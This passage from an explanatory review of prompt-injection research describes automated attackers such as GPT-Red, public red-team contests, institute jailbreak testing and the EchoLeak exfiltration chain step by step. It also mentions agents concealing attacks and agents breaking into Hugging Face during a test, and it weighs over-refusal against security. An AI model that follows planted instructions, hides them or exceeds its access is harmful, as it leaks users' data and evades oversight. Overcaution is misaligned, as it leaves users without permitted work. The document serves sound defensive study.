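The warning that helped produce the training data was itself a strong defence. Adding it to Gemini 2.0 reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario to 10.8%, whereas training alone left the rate at 94.6% on Gemini 2.5. The warning and training together reduced it to 6.2%. But the warning forbids the model to share private information, which users sometimes want it to do. Shi and colleagues also think the warning probably suits their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call,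 and may do worse against longer attacks.

They report that the training did not noticeably reduce ability. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. That is reassuring about conversation but is weak evidence about tasks that involve tools. Google has since replaced both models.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

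ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages in the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack this agent.

While reasoning about an attack, the attacking model can send a draft injection to a simulator, which returns the actions the Atlas agent would take and the agent's hidden reasoning. The attacking model revises and retests the draft several times before producing a final version. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the attacks it wanted to find could take tens or hundreds of steps, and it might not be clear until the end whether one had worked.

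In one attack the program found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the program also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, concentrating on attacks that the current one failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. Some of the attacks also led to changes outside the model, such as in monitoring. The company can copy techniques it sees real attackers using and put them through the same process. It published no success rates with the post, so readers cannot tell how much the update helped. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

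### GPT-Red

OpenAI used early versions of a more general attacker in training its models from GPT-5.2 onwards. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the full version, whose training started from GPT-5.5 and took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Two of the researchers, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, previously worked on Google's Gemini tests.

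GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models train at the same time. A round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could write, such as one email or one search result. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection to a file and runs it against the defender. It reads what happened, edits the file and tries again, then submits a final version.
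3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out. GPT-Red earns nothing for these.
4. The defender encounters the final injection in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Both models update their weights.

To get enough variety, Wallace and colleagues built attack scenarios from the ordinary tasks OpenAI uses to train its models, including web searches, email, calendars, programming and screenshots.

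During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a trick, then rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker started with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Its later attacks included text that imitated the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistook the attacker's decision for one it had already made.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different strengths. When they trained an early version against nine fixed models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks did not always work. The attacker had evidently learned to look for the weaknesses of particular models.

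GPT-Red was a strong attacker outside its training tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without testing it, did about as well as the human contestants had, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

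GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office, where an AI agent sets prices and takes orders over the messaging service Slack. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. It did this with false data that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

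### How much did GPT-Red help GPT-5.6?

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. For one test, Wallace and colleagues ranked the attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one set of tasks from each area and left out programming agents altogether. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out groups. Even a perfect model might not reach 100% because of scoring errors and ambiguous cases.

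GPT-Red then ran new attacks on each recent OpenAI model in the competition scenarios. Its success rate fell with every generation and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. This rate is an average over attempts, and GPT-Red could rehearse against the model during each one, so an attacker who tried many times would be more likely than that to succeed at least once. But the model was tested without the additional safeguards used in OpenAI's products, so attacks on those products should succeed less often.

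Other results look better but are weaker evidence. None of the human attacks saved from the competition worked on GPT-5.6, though the automatic scoring wrongly counted one as a success. But this was a static test, using attacks written for older models. In a different test, attacks came from the user's side and imitated the model's reasoning to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, and GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2%. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement.

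A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of self-play. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker. The model became most robust against user-side attacks when its attacker was also learning. Fixed attackers helped less, even when they could test and revise each attack.

An important limitation of OpenAI's live test of GPT-5.6 is that GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks. If GPT-Red consistently misses some kind of attack, GPT-5.6 will not have trained on it and the test will not reveal the weakness. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks.

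### Do more successful attacks make better training data?

Purple-teaming seems to imply that a red-teamer that breaks the model more often also produces better training data. He et al. tested this with PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train an attacker by reinforcement learning. PISmith is also one of the attacks used in SecPO's tests.

He and colleagues ran both programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested them in 40 cases from AgentDojo, using one static and two adaptive attacks that the training had not included. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B.

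They also tried two training methods. In one, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken on the same task without an injection. The other used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model only when it completed the user's task and ignored the injection. The table shows in how many of 40 cases the trained model obeyed the injection under the most effective of the three attacks. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacking program.

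| Model and training | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Attacks from PISmith | Attacks from PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons. Only the difference between 19 and 11 is large, and with 40 cases each, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. On Llama, the two programs had broken almost the same share of tasks (27% and 25%), so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of a higher success rate. The results are good evidence that more successes do not guarantee a better defence, but they do not show that more successes make it worse.

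He and colleagues blame mode collapse, the tendency of a trained model to keep producing the same few outputs. Once an attacking program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it gets as much reward for repeating the trick as for finding a new one. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the start. Training a model on thousands of such variants may fix only one weakness. Shi and colleagues also made most of their training data by rewriting a smaller set of injections, which may be one reason TAP still succeeded so often against Gemini 2.5.

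### Rewarding new tricks

To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned each description into a list of numbers and looked for a small set of basic tricks from which they could rebuild all the descriptions. This means minimising

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

Each column of X is one description, and each column of D is one basic trick. Γ contains the amount of each trick in each description. The first term is small when the tricks reproduce the descriptions well. The second term, weighted by α, helps keep the number of tricks in each description small.

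Another language model then judges how fully the known tricks explain a new injection, on a scale that He and colleagues convert to a score s between 0 and 1. PIPETTE's attacking program earns its usual reward for success plus a bonus based on

success × (1 − s),

where success is 1 or 0. A working injection that only rewords an old trick might have s at 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1. One that works in a new way might have s at 0.1 and a bonus of 0.9. A strange text that fails earns no bonus, however new it is. The program regularly adds its latest tricks to the list and keeps the old ones, so it can't collect the same bonus again by returning to an earlier trick.

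He and colleagues tested the three collections of tricks on a separate set of attacks, using a judge model to score how well the tricks explained them. By the end of training on Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's average score was about 0.6 and RL-Hammer's was about 0.2. PISmith's score stopped improving early in training. Nobody has compared the judge model's scores with human judgements.

In all four comparisons in the table, training on PIPETTE's attacks produced the most resistant model. That fits the explanation, but PIPETTE had also broken the most tasks and collected the most injections on both models. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity, and He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

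### Keeping the model useful

In the table, models that learned by copying look safest, but they became less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of legitimate AgentDojo tasks before training. It completed 30% after learning by copying on PIPETTE's attacks, and only 15% after doing so on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues suggest that such models learn to abandon a task whenever the outside text contains something like a command. Reinforcement learning preserved more of Llama's usefulness, but a single reward at the end of a long task doesn't identify which step was wrong.

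PIPETTE's defensive training deals with this in two ways. The model learns to check in its reasoning whether the latest outside text tries to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The other part relies on something only a developer has, which is exact knowledge of the planted text. After the model has produced an answer, the developer computes how likely each token y would have been under two added notes, one telling the model to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey:

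r(y) = log [ π(y | ignore) / π(y | obey) ].

A token that fits the user's task better than the attacker's has a positive r, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. The model gets feedback on individual tokens as well as on the final outcome. After this training on PIPETTE's attacks, Llama completed 41% of legitimate tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed 65%, up from 62%.

He and colleagues applied the complete method to larger models and ran the genetic search with about 250 tries per case. Successful attacks fell from 28 to 2 out of 40 on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 37 to 4 out of 40 on GPT-OSS-20B. With so few cases, the true rate behind 4 out of 40 could be from about 3% to 24%. The search used a small four-billion-parameter model to write its attacks and had no instructions for defeating PIPETTE specifically, so a stronger attacker would probably do better.

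PIPETTE goes through the cycle only once. As He and colleagues point out, training can introduce weaknesses that the original model did not have, and one pass cannot find them. A second round may be hard to start, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Self-play might avoid this problem, since the attacker improves while the defender is still beatable.

### Models that refuse too much

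Published injection figures for commercial models are hard to compare because developers and researchers allow different numbers of tries and run the models in different software. On the fixed injections of the DTaP benchmark, Chen and colleagues list attack success rates of 20.8% for GPT-5.5, 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.6% for their own model. Each ran in a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, which may explain part of the difference. These figures also don't measure how often attackers succeed if they keep trying, and GPT-Red's result for GPT-5.6 comes from a different test.

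An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much usefulness a model loses by resisting attacks. Claude Opus 5 followed only 2.2% of the DTaP injections, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's legitimate tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. The gap is only eight tasks, so some of it may be due to chance.

A rough calculation shows when such caution is worthwhile. Suppose these rates held in ordinary use and one task in 1,000 contained an injection. Over 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.5 would complete about 133 more legitimate tasks than Opus 5 and obey about 0.2 more injections. Opus 5 would be the better choice only if one hijacking did at least as much harm as about 700 unfinished tasks. If one task in ten contained an injection, the threshold would fall to between six and seven unfinished tasks. At either rate, Opus 5's caution could easily be worthwhile for an agent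 that sorts public bug reports and holds release tokens, but probably not for one that looks up recipes.

It seems possible to make a model more secure without making it refuse harmless tasks. SecPO's training left the Qwen model's score on AgentDyn unchanged, and PIPETTE's defensive training slightly raised the number of legitimate tasks that its smaller models completed. Both methods teach the model to finish the user's task despite the injection. Wallace and colleagues also rewarded their defenders for this and tested GPT-5.6 for needless refusals, but their main results all concern attacks.

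## What do outside testers find that developers miss?

A developer that tests its model with its own attacking program, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, can't learn about attacks the program never tries. Outsiders bring other methods and have less reason to hope that an attack fails. Government institutes, contestants in public competitions and independent researchers have all broken commercial systems that their developers had already tested. Some could read the scores of a developer's internal filters, while others had only an ordinary account.

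### Government institutes

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks on a computer and can use websites where its user is logged in. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, received early access, learned how the system worked and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new software vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

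At first the flaws looked useless because other protections stood in the way. OpenAI writes that CAISI thought so, while CyberScoop attributes the view to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, or taking over an agent by prompt injection, and the complete attack worked about half the time.

OpenAI did not explain how the parts fitted together. In general, an attacker outside an agent's session often can't reach a flaw in the software inside it. The agent is inside and reads text from outside, so an attacker who hijacks it may be able to make it trigger the flaw. Hijacking alone would give the attacker only what the agent's tools allow, but the software flaw can remove that limit. A software flaw tends to work every time, while a model may not obey an injection, which probably explains a success rate near 50%.

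As with Cline, someone who knew only software security or only machine learning could easily have missed the danger. CAISI's team included both kinds of expert and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That is too short to retrain and test a large model, so the company probably repaired the software or the protections around the model. Blocking one step was enough to stop this attack, but the agent may have remained just as easy to hijack.

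The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked on jailbreaks instead. From May 2025, it tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse, internal policy documents and the hidden reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections on request, so the testers could examine the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

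The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers. Some reports described gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful text enter or leave without passing through moderation. Training the monitoring models better would not have closed those gaps.

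As of August, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for many forbidden requests. But finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. This protection would do little against someone who could develop a jailbreak elsewhere.

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models that check users' messages and Claude's answers for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers could see the classifiers' scores during testing, so they could tell when an attack was getting closer to succeeding. They could also start with an unprotected model and add safeguards one at a time.

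Outside testers found that a false note saying a person had already reviewed the text could get it past an early classifier. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, which encoded the whole exchange, because a patch would have stopped only that version.

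These are the companies' own accounts of work that reflects well on them. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute confirm that the work took place, but they refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither post gives success rates before and after the changes. The 50% figure for ChatGPT Agent is the only measurement of an attack. The models involved are now obsolete.

### What a crowd can find

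Public competitions give testers much less access but attract many more of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that the company Gray Swan AI ran with help from UK AISI and several developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts.

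Each contestant saw a conversation between a user and an agent, knew which harmful action to aim for, and could write part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. The attack also had to stay hidden. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the injection had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the agent's actions, and a judge model scored whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack.

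Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. These rates understate how often the agents obeyed, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The published figures for Opus imply that it obeyed in about 2% of attempts and concealed the attack in a quarter of those. An injection that steals a password does harm even if the agent mentions the theft afterwards.

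Contestants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Opus in 13. They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus, an average of about 320 per scenario, so it resisted fairly long efforts in the other 24. On every model, however, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that get past a well-trained model seem to exploit something that most models share. Those that beat a weak model may rely on a mistake that better training has already removed. Contestants could adapt an idea from one model to another,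 which may have inflated the transfer rates.

One template accounted for 63 successful attacks, all from the same contestant. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the model treats the attacker's text as commands from whoever runs the simulation. Nobody could have known in advance which contestant would find it, which is a good argument for inviting hundreds of people.

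The contest made attacks somewhat easier than they are in practice, because real attackers rarely see the user's conversation or know the exact name of the action they want. Most models also ran with reasoning switched off. Against Kimi K2, the only model compared in both modes, 35% of the rerun attacks succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

An earlier contest on the same platform was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025, and that every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The lower rates in the later contest may reflect progress, but that contest used different scenarios and required concealment, so comparing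 the rates doesn't measure how much progress there was.

### EchoLeak, from report to repair

Many companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic says that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler attacks that take deep technical knowledge. Some independent researchers also do work of that depth. Aim Security, a start-up that protects companies' AI systems, spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operates. Copilot can search a company's emails and documents, and in January 2025 Aim showed that one email could make it leak them.

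Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study named after the flaw, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections lets it through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the email's hidden instruction and writes sensitive information into a web address in its answer. An output filter removes ordinary links, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
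4. The address claims to be that of an image, so the employee's software tries to load it without waiting for a click.
5. The software loads images only from approved sites. One of them, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch other addresses on request, and so it delivered the information to the attacker.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, which left the employee no way to trace the leak. Microsoft had put a defence at nearly every step, and each failed for a different reason. Two of the failures happened because a model misjudged the email. The classifier let it through, and Copilot followed its instructions. The overlooked link notation, the automatic loading of images and the approved Teams service are familiar kinds of web security problem.

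Microsoft took about five months to fix this. In Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Aim co-founder Adir Gruss says the problem was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. The company tried a fix in April, then discovered further problems in May. Aim held back its findings until the fix was complete and published them on 11 June.

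Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming material, and adding an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These measures close the routes by which information left. They don't make the model better at recognising a disguised instruction, and Gruss thinks a lasting fix would require redesigning how agents handle trusted and untrusted text.

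EchoLeak shows what was possible in a widely used product, but it is not evidence that anyone lost data. Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5.

### Why ordinary disclosure fits models badly

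Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the vendor, wait for a patch and then publish. The flaw gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. This system assumes that a flaw is in a specific place in the code, that anyone with the right input can reproduce it, and that a patch removes it.

A model's tendency to obey a certain kind of text has no single location, because it results from billions of weights that also produce the model's useful behaviour. EchoLeak's entry in GCVE's public copy of the catalogue puts the flaw in a category for software that fails to neutralise "special elements", such as the punctuation that turns a database entry into a command. That category describes the overlooked link notation fairly well. It doesn't describe the model's tendency to obey an email that asks for confidential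 files, because a request in ordinary language contains no special elements.

Reproducing the flaw is also less certain. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half still worked on models in the Claude and GPT families. A developer who tries a reported attack once might see nothing and close the report. If the attack works half the time, five attempts reduce the chance of missing it to about 3%. The same uncertainty makes it hard to confirm a repair, because an attack that used to work once in 200 tries will usually fail 50 times in a row even if the developer has fixed nothing.

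Retraining a large model to fix a reported weakness takes much longer than editing a line of code, and developers have to check that it hasn't damaged other abilities or opened new weaknesses. A filter can block the reported wording within hours, but an adaptive attacker will reword it. Developers therefore tend to repair the surrounding software first, as OpenAI probably did with ChatGPT Agent. That can be the right decision, but a report marked "fixed" may then mean only that developers have blocked one route of attack.

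Attacks that transfer between models also complicate disclosure. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its own code can usually keep it quiet until the patch is ready. But an attack that beats the strongest model may also work on half a dozen competitors' products, so the researcher has to decide whom to tell. Similar designs can share a weakness even if the exact text of an attack does not transfer. In June 2025, the month Aim published EchoLeak, other researchers reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI. An email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's research agent search the user's inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August.

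For its contest, Gray Swan had to decide whom to tell about thousands of attacks at once. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. CAISI and UK AISI received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. This keeps the most dangerous attacks out of circulation, but the attacks that beat Opus, which worked best on other developers' models, went to Anthropic and the two institutes. OpenAI and Google would learn of them only if someone passed them on.

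*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general arrangement. Researchers would report flaws in a standard form, and a shared channel would send each report to all the developers it might concern. The paper also calls for legal protection for people who test in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier proposal with the same lead author, asks developers to promise not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. OpenAI protected UK AISI from suspension by switching off its bans. If an independent researcher ran the same tests, the monitoring system would be unable to distinguish them from an attacker.

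That resemblance is also the best reason for caution, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Developers also object to publishing some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company prefers to show such material to chosen evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. This may be reasonable for working attacks and details of safeguards, but it is less convincing for success rates, which are far more useful to customers than to attackers.

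### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. The idea covers not just manipulated inputs but how a company develops and controls its models in general.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need to work inside AI companies. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that outsiders have usually received a model shortly before its release. By then it may already have caused harm inside the company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test, and Apollo says no test of the final model could have caught this. Many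 risks also depend on a company's procedures, which a tester can't examine through a user account.

The same reasoning applies to prompt injection tests. A published attack success rate doesn't show how many other tests the developer ran, whether the attacks resembled those used in training, or which reports nobody acted on. Someone who can read internal documents and question the staff could find out.

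On 18 September, Anthropic named its first partner, Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will red-team models and test their safeguards, among other work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic itself will pay for Accenture's work. The two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

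METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got considerably more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

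Other partners get less. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, is at that level while it reviews one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. METR's terms are better than one would expect from that report.

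Six people still have to examine a very large company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He contrasts this with bank supervision, which has decades of established practice and places whole teams of resident examiners in large banks. He thinks six examiners are better than none, but considers them a pilot.

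OpenAI moved more slowly, and a dispute with its staff complicated matters. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reposted CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But embedded evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and one of the dismissed men wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

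On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different promise, the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in late September. That accord asks only that companies work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

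Both companies' pledges have led to contracts, and Anthropic's pledge has also led to desks and computers for six outsiders. METR had not yet issued its first report from inside the company when Anthropic announced the arrangement. The report will have to describe the limits of METR's access as well as its findings, and METR has said it will include both.

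## What limits the damage when a model is fooled?

Web developers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database its commands and its data separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have such a remedy because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

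David C treats a language model as a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He advises designers to make successful injections less likely and to limit what they can do, mainly through ordinary software rules that constrain the system's actions. Designers should plan for an attacker who can directly use every tool the model can call. If they can't accept the worst result, the job may not suit a language model.

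This forecast is unproven, but tests of trained models so far support it. Even SecPO's model followed some injected instructions when an attacker could keep searching for ones that worked.

### Four controls on one email assistant

Suppose the email assistant described earlier obeys a planted instruction and tries to forward private emails to a stranger. What happens next depends on the software around the model.

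Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. An assistant that summarises messages needs to read them but not to send any. Without a sending tool, it cannot follow an injected instruction to send one. The attacker can still distort the summary, for instance by making the assistant leave out a warning from the bank. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there. An assistant that logs in with the user's own password can do whatever the user can, including deleting the mailbox. David C recommends a stricter version of least privilege, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an assistant that opens a stranger's email can then do no more than the stranger could.

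Many users want an assistant that sends replies, so the developer may add a confirmation step. The user then sees a draft to an unknown address and can refuse it. This works only if the message the user approves is the one that goes out. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a way to ensure this. Trusted software outside the model writes out the whole request in a fixed form, including the recipient, and computes a code from it:

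h = HMAC(k, request).

HMAC is a standard function that gives a different code if anything in the request changes, and k is a key that the model never sees. The approval applies only to that code. Before sending the request, a separate program recomputes the code and refuses if the recipient has changed or if someone has already used the approval. Checks like this don't help when users approve everything without reading it, which they tend to do if the assistant asks too often.

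Blocking connections to servers the developer hasn't approved stops a hijacked assistant from sending them private text by loading a web address that contains it. But email is also an outgoing connection, so the developer has to restrict recipients too. Information can also leak through approved sites, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, where it left through an approved Teams service.

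Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines these ideas into a simple test. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The email assistant that forwards correspondence has all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from the real mailbox, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its combination partway through a job. For example, it could research on the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

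Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results, such as false information in an answer, and that some useful background agents won't fit within it. The rule also depends on the designer correctly listing what an agent can reach. For example, a designer who overlooked the shared cache that led to the release tokens might have approved Cline's issue workflow.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

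CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies such controls to each piece of data. It grew out of Simon Willison's 2023 proposal for an assistant with two language models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Willison (2025) explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

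1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. If the email also says to forward the inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one.
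4. The email may still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. The interpreter therefore labels the address as derived from the email.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address isn't on the trusted list, it can ask the user.

CaMeL added the labels and the policy check to Willison's design, which had no protection against the swapped address. Each label records where a value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). A policy can therefore also stop the assistant from sending a confidential file to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

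Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date, and each one applies to a single tool call. CaMeL can't naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as a security team's requirement that its agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues, who give this example, add a check that models every path the plan could take and tests the rule on each one before the agent does anything. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and can repair the plan.

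### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

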